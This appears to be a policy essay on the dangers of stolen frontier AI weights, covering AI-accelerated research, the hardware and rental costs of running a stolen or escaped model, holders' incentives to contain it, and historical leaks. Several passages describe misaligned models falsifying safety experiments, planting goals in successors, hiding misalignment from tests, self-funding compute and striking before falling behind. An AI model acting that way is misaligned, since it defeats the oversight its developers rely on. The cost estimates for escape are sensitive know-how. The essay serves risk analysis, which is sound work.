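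After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many people in the field were surprised, including METR's own team. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

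These figures describe Claude at a company with many researchers and enormous computers. Someone other than Claude still led 74% of the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's finding as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A state with a decent AI laboratory could supply the missing people and get much of the speed-up, but a criminal group mostly couldn't, and neither could an escaped model, at least for now.

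The speed-up also helps the company that was robbed. If the stolen model doubles the pace of research for both the thief and the company, the company still pulls away, because it has more hardware and will soon have a better model to do the research with. The thief catches up only if compute matters less than cleverness, and the evidence on that conflicts. Pachocki says that computing power is the main driver of progress and that even algorithmic advances tend to go to those who have it, which supports Ngo's view. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who said that gains in compute efficiency appear to make up a very large part of the recent acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if software improvements speed up further software improvements,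 measures of computing power would soon be a poor guide to what the leading developers can do.

These two views can be reconciled. Large companies may need their computers to discover a more efficient method, but a thief who learns it could use it on a much smaller machine. Anthropic apparently thinks so. McCandlish explained that it redacted parts of METR's report partly because they might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would be of little use if only hardware mattered. Someone who steals training code and research notes along with the weights may therefore get more lasting value from the notes.

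A thief who uses a stolen misaligned model to help build its successor may not realise that he is giving it influence over the successor's goals. Clymer and colleagues list ways a misaligned model could abuse this role inside its own developer's laboratory. It could write training data that passes its goals to the next model, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report bad behaviour when developers use it to grade other systems. A thief's laboratory would probably be worse at catching any of this. The stolen model's goals could then survive in a current model even when the original file was three generations out of date, so the danger would persist and might grow with time.

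A self-improving model might not need a human holder for this. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has sketched "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). How fast such an agent could improve is limited by how much computing power it could get.

### If the damage comes early

A stolen model takes time to fall behind, so falling behind gives little protection in the first months. That could be especially bad for computer security. Pachocki says models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and that there is a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with the best models. If someone steals one of those models during that window, attackers will have the same tool as defenders, who will have to find and fix flaws before the attackers exploit them.

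The thief may even be able to use the model sooner than its owner. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It imposed its strictest security rules on work with the model, and eleven days later a significant number of tasks were still on hold until staff could move them to better-protected systems. Someone who had stolen Astra on 7 August would not have had to follow those rules. OpenAI's caution was sensible, but it would have delayed the defenders while the thief went ahead.

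The theft can have lasting effects because some of what the model produces in those months would remain dangerous after the model is gone. People can still use a workable weapon design after deleting the model that wrote it. Hidden access that the model plants in a power company's network stays there until somebody finds it.

Falling behind could also make early harm more likely. A misaligned model that can reason about its position would see that it will never be stronger relative to its opponents than it is now. If it wants something that people would try to prevent, waiting makes success less likely. States have sometimes started wars because they expected a rival to overtake them. A model that expected to build its own successor would have less reason to hurry.

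However, a catastrophe usually takes more than a capable model. Making a pathogen requires a laboratory, materials and people, and a model that has to act before it falls behind has less time to arrange these without being noticed. If it needs eighteen months to arrange a disaster and open models catch up within eight months, defenders will have had far better tools than the stolen model for much of that time. The objection is therefore strong against slow plans that somebody can interrupt, but weak against quick ones.

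### If a rival catches up

The harm might also come from a model that nobody stole. A company several months ahead of its rivals can use some of that time for safety work and still be first. If a rival steals its best model, especially one that speeds up research, much of that lead disappears and both companies have reason to hurry.

Safety work is expensive enough for this to matter. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it monitors, money that a rival saves by skipping the monitoring. Altman and Brockman write in their proposal that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Anthropic used 6% of its research and development computing power for safety work in one week of July 2026, by its own count, reported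 in Infobae. If Anthropic had lost its lead because of a theft, that share would presumably have been one of the easier things to cut.

Governments would also lose time. Clymer and colleagues argue that society's protective measures depend on the time between a company telling governments about a dangerous capability and reckless or malicious people getting it. When they wrote, in 2025, the British and American testing institutes assessed models only before companies released them. A thief who took an internal model could have had the capability before any government knew it existed, leaving no time for those measures. Having more developers at the frontier also makes it harder to agree on safety practices.

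The theft could lead to a lasting disaster even if the thief guarded his copy perfectly and deleted it after a year. It could push somebody to train a more powerful model in a hurry and skip the checks that would have exposed that model's aims. This could happen even if the stolen model weren't misaligned, although a rival who builds on a misaligned model is more likely to cause the disaster.

It is hard to say how much time would be lost to a theft, and some of its effects work in the opposite direction. One reply to Stein-Perlman's argument about stolen models was that leaks would make AI companies less profitable, and that this might do more good than keeping the weights secret, presumably because investors would fund less AI development. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that proliferation might strengthen defences against misuse and keep power from concentrating in a few hands, but they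 still advise caution until society has shown it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

Another reply was that every company likely to build very capable systems will scale up as fast as it can anyway, so a theft takes away little safety time. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay suggest that this is too pessimistic, since both companies slowed down while competitors were close behind. But they have given up only weeks so far, and a rival with stolen weights might make them unwilling to give up even that much.

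## Could thieves run the model, and at what scale?

To use a stolen model, a thief has to run it, and the hardware for running a frontier model is expensive and scarce. Without that hardware, a thief may be unable to do much with the model, even in the first months, while it is still near the frontier. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips with uranium. They expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. They want governments to know where the chips are and to stop smugglers from supplying them to terrorists and small pariah states.

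Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, extended the argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) to a future in which models become more capable mainly by computing for longer on each task. Once a company has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies at once, millions of them by Amodei's estimate. If each task needs 100 times as much computation, those chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A thief would need just as much computation for each task, so Ord argues that running the model on anything like its developer's scale would cost the thief much more than the developer spent on training it.

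Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that studied weight security, said in a 2024 interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the computation for inference is "negligible" compared with training. He and Ord seem to be considering different thieves. Nevo worries most about someone who uses the model for one terrible act, which may take very few copies, while Ord's thief wants to use it as the developer does. The protection a hardware shortage offers therefore depends on how much hardware each use needs.

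### What inference needs

A language model generates one token at a time, and computing each token may use any of the model's weights. The weights therefore have to be in the fast memory of the processors, usually graphics chips (GPUs). Nvidia's H100, the standard GPU in 2024, has 80 gigabytes of this memory. Running a larger model requires splitting it across several GPUs.

The chips also have to do about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, for each weight the model uses. Many large models now reduce this arithmetic by dividing into hundreds of blocks, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but activates 104 billion at a time, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The hardware still has to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory, as Business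 Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* explains.

Running the model also requires moving data. Inside a chip, moving the weights from memory to the arithmetic units takes the same time whether the chip uses them for one request or a hundred, so operators process many requests together. Between machines, intermediate results travel over a network, which is usually much slower. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) presents a simplified calculation that ignores network limits, in which the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. The range is much wider in real systems, and the paper attributes the difference to network bandwidth. A thief with badly connected machines therefore has to accept slow answers or pay a lot for fast ones.

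### A ten-terabyte model on rented servers

In the 2024 exchange between Ngo and Greenblatt about self-replicating models, one participant estimated how well a rogue model could run on rented servers with an ordinary data-centre connection between them. The calculation goes like this:

1. The model takes up 10 terabytes at one byte per weight, so it has 10 trillion weights. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. Sixteen servers could barely hold the weights. Twenty have 12.8 terabytes, which leaves 2.8 terabytes for the text the model is working on.
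2. A quarter of the weights are active for each token. That makes 2.5 trillion weights and 5 trillion operations. Each server holds a twentieth of the model, so it does 250 billion of them.
3. For each token, a server sends the next one a list of 32,768 numbers. At one byte per number, that is about 32 kilobytes. A link that carries 1 gigabyte per second can pass on about 30,000 tokens per second. The estimate halves this to 15,000, since links rarely run at full capacity.
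4. At 15,000 tokens per second, each server does 3.75 quadrillion operations per second. Eight H100s can do nearly 16 quadrillion at this precision, so they would be about 24% busy.

The participant concluded that such a link is borderline but probably good enough. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on sending each number in a single byte. At two bytes, which is also common, the limit would be 15,000 tokens per second before allowing for imperfect use of the link.

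The estimate also leaves out the time for reading the weights from memory. When a server handles many requests together, it has to read nearly all of its 500 gigabytes for each batch, which takes eight H100s about 0.019 seconds. Each token passes through twenty servers in turn, so it takes at least 0.37 seconds. The model can therefore add at most about 2.7 tokens per second to any one text, which is slower than most people talk. To produce 15,000 tokens per second, the servers would have to work on more than 5,000 texts at once. Each text would then have about half a gigabyte of working memory, which is tight for long tasks, so total output is probably lower. Even so, a single copy of the model could work on a large number of tasks at once, though slowly.

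Renting 160 H100s for a year comes to 1.4 million GPU-hours. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the price of completed rentals at $2.74 per hour and the median advertised price at $3.53, which would come to $3.8 million and $4.9 million for the year. Nebius, a large rental company, has charged $4.50 since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, the year would cost $6.3 million.

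At the lowest of these prices, 1,000 tokens would cost about 0.8 cents, not far above the half cent that Nevo quoted. He is right that this is cheap compared with a training bill in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But nobody can rent a small fraction of the cluster and get a small fraction of the output, because the model needs all its weights in memory to run.

### What newer models and chips change

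Kimi K3 shows what hardware a very large model needs in 2026, because its weights are public and engineers have published their setups. Most of its weights take up four bits each. The files total 1.56 terabytes, according to the rental company Spheron, and don't fit in the memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one server with eight B300s, a newer chip with more memory. The setup instructions in vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) also include a pair of servers with eight H200s each. The table gives the smallest of these setups for each chip and its yearly cost at Nebius's October prices.

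| Chip | Number needed for Kimi K3 | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32 | $1.26 million |
| B200 | 16 | $1.19 million |
| H200 | 16 | $0.76 million |
| B300 | 8 | $0.67 million |

K3 is smaller than the model in the 2024 estimate, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how large their secret models are. But the same hardware would also make a larger model easier to run. At four bits per weight, the 10 trillion weights in the 2024 estimate take up 5 terabytes, which would fit on three B300 servers. A thief would then need 24 chips instead of 160 and pay about $2 million a year instead of $6.3 million on the same price list. Storing weights at lower precision can make a model less capable if its developer did not train it for that. Moonshot trained K3 for it, starting with the first stage of fine-tuning, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

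Newer hardware also makes K3 much faster for a single user. On 16 closely linked GB300 chips, vLLM produced 118 tokens per second, compared with 2.7 on the twenty older servers. Adding a small helper model that drafts several tokens for K3 to check in one pass raised the speed to 370 tokens per second.

Newer model designs help a thief less if the network between the servers is slow. K3 uses about one in 27 of its weights for each token, whereas the 2024 estimate assumed one in four. If the ten-terabyte model were as sparse as K3, the arithmetic per token would fall to less than a sixth, but the link between the servers would still carry only 15,000 tokens per second. The H100s would be under 4% busy, and the thief would still have to pay for them. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems of 64 or more closely linked chips, which large data centres have but a thief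 with a few scattered servers doesn't.

A thief with old weights will see his costs fall only if hardware gets cheaper, but in 2026 it became more expensive to rent. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents rose from January 2026 by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

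Someone with little money can still run a large model slowly. *Kimi K2.6 for Local AI in 2026*, a hobbyist's guide, describes a machine costing around $4,000, with ordinary memory and no GPU, that runs a heavily compressed version of K2.6 at about 10 tokens per second. K2.6 is the trillion-weight open model that caught up with GPT-5 in April. Compressing it this much probably makes it less capable, and the guide's figures are not careful measurements. If they are roughly right, though, one person at home could run a somewhat weakened equal of GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, and generate about 860,000 tokens a day.

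### What a shortage prevents

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimated that one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while serving thousands of users takes thousands. The 2026 setups for K3 are at or below the bottom of that range. A thief limited to 30 good chips by a shortage could therefore still run a model of this size.

A thief's hardware will limit how much work he gets out of the model. To match the 30,000 agents that Anthropic ran at once, he would need five or six clusters of 160 H100s each, even on the generous assumptions of the 2024 estimate. They would cost him over $20 million a year, and every agent would be slow. Some uses depend on this kind of volume. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of an AI hacking agent that becomes more effective by scanning many databases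 and trying many attacks.

A thief with little hardware can also use less computation per task, which makes the model weaker. Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that multiplying the computation per task by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying its pre-training computation by five (0.7 of an order of magnitude). By that rule, a thief who can use only a hundredth of the developer's computation per task gets results like those of a model with a twenty-fifth of the pre-training computation. But Ord points out that someone could instead concentrate an enormous amount of computation on a few important tasks, until adding more stops improving the answers.

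The hardware needed for fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model, depends on the method. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the chips have to hold information about how to change each weight as well as the weights themselves. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on K3's training, puts this at tens of terabytes for K3 and estimates that training a model of this size takes upwards of a thousand GPUs. Lighter methods leave the original weights alone and train a small number of extra ones, which takes far less memory. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a much smaller model, for very little money. A shortage of chips may therefore stop a thief from rebuilding the model's character deeply enough to remove aims he didn't know it had, but it is less likely to stop him from removing its refusals.

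Training a successor from scratch needs by far the most chips. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors that training a model with about 800 billion active weights would take around 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to a leaked transcript described in OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, and Liang was making a rough estimate in conversation. If such a model were as sparse as K3, it would have about 21 trillion weights, and some fifty chips of that generation could hold it at four bits per weight. Training it would therefore take about a thousand times as many chips as running it. A chip shortage can easily prevent training and still leave plenty of chips for inference.

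### States and large companies

DeepSeek is in roughly this position. Liang wanted 200,000 Huawei chips, more than a quarter of the 750,000 that Huawei expects to make for all Chinese AI companies in 2026, according to Transformer. He could get 16,000. He counts four Huawei chips as one Nvidia chip, which makes those equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips, though he did not specify whether he meant for training or inference. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that larger internet companies got more. Liang thought they needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

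OKdiario reports that DeepSeek also has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. If these are comparable to H100s, they could hold 125 copies of the ten-terabyte model's weights, or about 600 copies of K3's. So although DeepSeek complains of a crippling shortage, it could start using a stolen model immediately if it diverted chips from other work.

The shortage would still limit the use of a stolen model to speed up AI research, which is what makes an unreleased model most attractive to a rival state. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" in 2026 on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. A thief with DeepSeek's resources would get at most about an eighth of the work from that system, with no compute left for the experiments it proposed. Ord's objection is strongest here. A government could quickly provide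 more compute by taking chips from its other companies, but that would be a considerable sacrifice.

Export controls are supposed to maintain this difference, but they work imperfectly. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, says Moonshot almost certainly trained K3 on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, which it either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Moonshot had not publicly responded to the accusations about restricted chips when K3's weights came out. If Kratsios is right, the controls didn't stop a company from training a model close to the frontier, so they would hardly stop a state from finding three servers to run one.

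In July 2026, Congress was considering two bills aimed at these gaps for inclusion in the annual defence act. The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from using American cloud computing, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to verify their location. Both could make it harder to assemble tens of thousands of chips, but they would not affect the chips that a state already has in its own data centres.

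### Criminal groups and escaped models

Criminals and escaped models have no data centres of their own, so denying them hardware looks more promising. The price alone is an obstacle. In Segerie's example, a self-replicating model rents a processor for $1 an hour. The smallest unit that can run K3 costs $76 an hour at Nebius's prices, and the cluster for the ten-terabyte model costs about $440 an hour even at the lower market price. A successful criminal group could pay that, but an escaped model would have to find the money from its first hour, unless it used hardware that somebody else was paying for. Once it had the cluster, it could work on thousands of tasks at once and would need to earn only about nine cents an hour from each, so getting started is likely to be harder than carrying on.

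People disagree about whether anyone could stop thieves from buying or renting the hardware. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop a rogue model from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computation. Greenblatt doubted this, because it would mean controlling who buys or rents eight-GPU servers, which are standard equipment for thousands of businesses. Another commenter had rented three the week before without anyone checking their identity.

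Wijk went further than Greenblatt. He argued that so many untracked GPUs were spread around the world that keeping a capable rogue model away from all of them would be unrealistic. If some countries imposed strict controls, others might adopt looser ones to attract business. He added that governments have found it very difficult to eliminate hacker networks and insurgent groups completely, even with great resources. But he did not expect rogue models to get even 5% of the world's GPUs. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and out of more of it as manufacturers and governments took more care over new chips.

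Ngo and Wijk may both be right, but about different amounts of hardware. Eight GPUs are easy to overlook among millions, while 8,000 need a large building, a lot of electricity and a supplier who would probably ask questions. Since 2024, higher rental prices have made each chip harder to afford, but a model of a given size now needs far fewer chips.

Existing rules do little about small amounts of computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that compute rules in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere set thresholds for the computation used to train a model. Someone who only runs a stolen model never reaches those thresholds, however dangerous the model is. The paper proposes monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference instead. This is harder, partly because a company can spread inference over many locations much more easily than training, as Ord notes.

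Software may be a greater obstacle for criminals than the rules. The developers of vLLM had to redesign part of their program to run K3 efficiently, and they had Moonshot's cooperation. A thief gets no such help with a secret model, and Nevo acknowledges that one can't always work out the full architecture from the weights. But a thief who could reach the weights could probably also reach some of the code that runs them, and he could get help from AI. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising the low-level code for its chips. The software obstacle will probably shrink as public models improve at programming.

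### When scarcity doesn't help

Hardware shortages protect people best against harms that require many copies of a model working for a long time. The single terrible act Nevo describes may need very little hardware. At 118 tokens per second, a single conversation with K3 produces 100,000 tokens, about the length of a book, in 14 minutes. If the model generated a hundred tokens of reasoning for each token of the final text, this would take about a day. One server would therefore be enough to get a weapon design from a model capable of producing one, but making the weapon would still require a laboratory.

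A single copy of a misaligned model may also be enough to do harm if the firm that stole it has put that copy in charge of its computer systems. How much harm it can do then depends mostly on what the firm has connected it to.

The holder can also use the large model to train a much smaller one. Running the ten-terabyte model at 15,000 tokens per second for a year would produce about 470 billion tokens, and the smaller model could learn to imitate the best of them. Ord describes a version of this that AI companies can use themselves, in which they let a model compute for a long time on each problem and then train a new model to give similar answers directly. The smaller model would probably lose some of the original's ability, especially on unfamiliar problems, but the holder could run it on far cheaper machines. It might also inherit some of the original's unintended aims. Limiting the number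 of large clusters would then do little to limit the number of copies.

Thieves could keep the weights until they are able to run them. Ten terabytes fit on a single large hard drive, and the data will last as long as somebody occasionally copies it to a new one. In about two years, the hardware needed for the ten-terabyte model shrank from 160 chips to 24, mainly because newer chips have more memory and models can store their weights in half the space. If the next few years bring similar changes, a group that can't run the model today will be able to run it later, even if chip rents stay high. Any biological knowledge in the file will still be there. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix the software the model could attack or to prepare for a pandemic. Otherwise, the group will eventually be able to afford to run a model that is as dangerous as when it was stolen.

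## Would whoever holds the stolen weights contain them?

A group that keeps a stolen model long enough will probably be able to run it eventually, but self-interest may make the group careful. A state that steals a model would want to keep other thieves from getting it. A misaligned model is also dangerous first of all to the people who run it, since it operates on their computers and with their passwords. If the holder understands this, it will take over the developer's job of containing the model, and the theft will only have moved the danger from one secure site to another.

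### Reasons to be careful

Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish weights it has stolen, because it would suffer diplomatically if the world knew it had robbed an American company. The developer would probably recognise its own model. Banerjee suggests that it could train the model in advance to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model that appears online. A state that published the weights, or sold access to them over the internet, would give the developer proof of the theft and give its own rivals the model for nothing. The American government could retaliate with sanctions or tighter limits on chips.

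The passphrase gives a thief another reason to be careful. A company that can train one hidden reaction into a model can train in others, such as leaving flaws in any code the model writes for a foreign army. An intelligence service that thought of this would treat stolen weights like any other software from an adversary and run them on machines with no outside connection. The service would be guarding against the American company, but the isolation would also work against the model.

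Governments also have reason to fear an AI they cannot control. China's position matters most because few other countries could make as much use of a stolen frontier model, though there is no public evidence that China has stolen one. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that loss of control comes first in the framework's new list of principles. The drafters want humans to keep the final say at critical stages, and they recommend "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the main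 objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He also wrote that humanity's long-term survival was among the things at stake.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for Chinese readers, though outsiders might suspect that all this is for show. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and Chinese standards bodies turned parts of the first version into technical standards within months. Sheehan and Singer also think it reflects the party's fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. That fear is believable, because the government's binding AI rules have mostly been about controlling what chatbots say. But the framework is not binding. They add that China still gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in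 rhetoric, and that its testing for frontier risks lags behind America's.

President Xi Jinping has taken the same position with Donald Trump. He urged human control of AI at the White House on 24 September 2026 (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). He did so again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

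This agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Even if both governments kept to it, it would hardly restrain a stolen model, because it covers decisions to use force, and a thief would probably want the model to write software, find flaws in foreign networks or speed up AI research. Trump also told the summit that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, so for now a state's restraint would have to come from its own policy.

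### Secrecy, restriction and disuse

Containing a stolen model could mean keeping the files secret, restricting what the model may do, or not running it at all. The motives described so far are much stronger reasons for secrecy than for the other two.

A holder who wants exclusive use and fears exposure has strong reason to guard the files, but much less reason to leave them unused. The developer still has the original, so the holder gains nothing from the theft until he runs the model, studies it or sells it. If he had thought the model too dangerous to run, he probably wouldn't have stolen it, and he would only change his mind if he learned something new afterwards.

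How practical it is to restrict the model depends on what the thief wants it to do. He can keep it off the internet fairly easily if he wants it to analyse documents, but he has to connect it to foreign networks if he wants it to break into them. A laboratory that uses the model for AI research can disconnect the building, but it has to give the model code, training data and chips. Isolation then makes it harder for the model to copy itself to a rented server, but doesn't stop it from passing its aims on to the next model the laboratory trains.

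Secrecy can even make the model harder to restrict. A company that admits to having a model can hire outside testers, publish what it finds and learn from other companies' mistakes. A secret project has only its own staff, and its leaders may hide the model's origin from most of them. An engineer who thinks his colleagues trained the model has no particular reason to ask whether its aims differ from theirs.

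### Four precedents

The Soviet Union's handling of the stolen plutonium bomb design is the best historical case for containment by a thief. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos from 1944. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb in 1945, and on 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a near copy. Its leaders kept the design secret and hid its origin even from most of the scientists on the project. The case is imperfect because the Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb in 1957 and went back on the promise only in 1959.

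The Soviet Union kept the stolen bomb design secret, but it also built the bomb as fast as it could. The analogy also makes stolen AI models look easier to contain than they would be. A bomb has no aims of its own, so the Soviet Union only had to guard its weapons against people, while the thief of a misaligned model would also have to guard against the model. And few people could have used a leaked bomb design, because building a bomb takes reactors, plutonium and years of work. Weights are a finished product, so anyone with a few servers can run a leaked copy.

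Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. At the end of 1975 he took designs for Urenco's centrifuges home to Pakistan, which used them to make material for its nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The sales came to light after Western governments stopped a shipment to Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Investigators later found electronic copies of a bomb design on his associates' computers.

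How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed. Khan ran the country's enrichment programme, and if he acted largely on his own, he made money by selling what he had stolen despite Pakistan's strong interest in keeping it to itself. The same could happen in any state that holds a stolen model, because dozens of officials and engineers would have access to the files. A model would also be easier to sell, because the buyer needs only a hard drive and some rented servers. Khan's customers needed thousands of precisely made parts, and Libya never got its plant working. But a dishonest official would have to sell the model within months, before newer models drove down the price, whereas centrifuge designs kept their value for decades.

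The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and reportedly used it for more than five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. On 12 May attackers used it in WannaCry, a worm that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. On 27 June others used it in NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

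The NSA wanted exclusive use of EternalBlue as much as any thief would want it of a stolen model, and it had some of the best security specialists in the world. Its loss of the program suggests that motive and skill don't guarantee secrecy. A stolen model may be easier to keep secret, because EternalBlue was a small file, while a large model fills terabytes, and an alert network operator may notice that much data leaving. But a leaked model would be harder to defend against, because no single patch would protect people from everything a capable model can do. Computer owners could close the flaw EternalBlue exploited by installing a patch that Microsoft released in March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the program.

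In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, and in July it published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. Muffett reports in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* that less than two years after the first leak of a major company's model, enthusiasts were running a model of 671 billion weights on PCs that cost $1,500.

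Muffett, a computer security specialist, compares controlling weights to controlling Unix, an operating system that belonged to the phone company AT&T. Universities received its source code under severe legal restrictions, which people largely ignored from about 1975 to 1995. They copied the code among themselves and hoarded it because having it gave them influence. He concludes that guarding frontier weights is pointless and that companies should compete by giving their work away. That may be good commercial advice, but it doesn't follow for a model that is dangerous to release. The people who copied Unix and LLaMA had no reason to fear what they were copying, and few of them risked more than a lost licence, whereas a state laboratory could threaten its staff with prison.

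These cases differ most in how many people could copy the files and in what those people stood to gain. Suppose each organisation with a copy has a 2% chance per year of leaking it (an invented figure). With one organisation, the chance of a leak within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the first holder shares the model with four allies, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In the first year alone, it is 2% with one holder and about 10% with five.

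Secrecy therefore helps most against dangers that fade. If a holder guards the files well for two years, the model will probably have lost its edge in hacking by then. But if the model can help someone make a pathogen, the holder has to keep the files secret until the world is much better prepared for one, and even a disciplined state may not manage that.

### Would the holder know?

A government that fears uncontrollable AI will restrain a stolen model only if it suspects that the model is uncontrollable. This is hard to establish even for the company that trained it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged it very unlikely that the company's models had severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. Anthropic based this judgment on its experience with earlier models, training processes it had deliberately designed to go wrong, the way it had trained these models, and tests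 of the finished models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

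Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. They were judging whether the company had proved its case, so their criticism is not evidence that the models are misaligned. But it suggests that a thief would know little, because he would have to make the same judgement with less information. Unless he also stole the training records and the results of earlier experiments, he could repeat only the tests.

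A misaligned model could also spoil test results more easily than other evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) cautioned that alignment tests may be less reliable when models recognise them as tests. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its August assessment. It also lists the possibility that misalignment confined to particular contexts is harder to find and more harmful than it expects. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that in October the company told prospective investors that more capable models had become better at concealing misaligned objectives, and that AI systems used to assess other models had also misbehaved.

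A thief may be readier than the developer to believe that something is wrong with the model, because he has no product to launch and no reputation to protect. An intelligence service checking the model for a deliberately planted trap might find misalignment that nobody intended. But a model that does excellent work until it has enough access to act against its new owners could pass such a search, and they would trust it more with each month of good work.

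The METR reviewers' main reason for reassurance is also temporary. If a model is safe largely because it isn't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, whoever steals a more capable successor won't have that protection.

### Taking the risk anyway

A holder who suspects misalignment may still use the model. Let B be the benefit he expects from it, L his own loss if it causes a catastrophe, and q the probability he assigns to that catastrophe. Using the model looks worthwhile to him if B is greater than q × L, or equivalently if q is below B/L. If B is 1 and L is 20, he will use the model unless he puts the probability of a catastrophe above 5%.

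Other countries share the catastrophe but not the benefit. If the loss to the whole world is 100, using the model is a bad bet for the world if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. Between 1% and 5%, a selfish holder who makes no mistakes will run a model that everyone else would want switched off. So even a holder who wants to avoid disaster will usually take less care than others would like.

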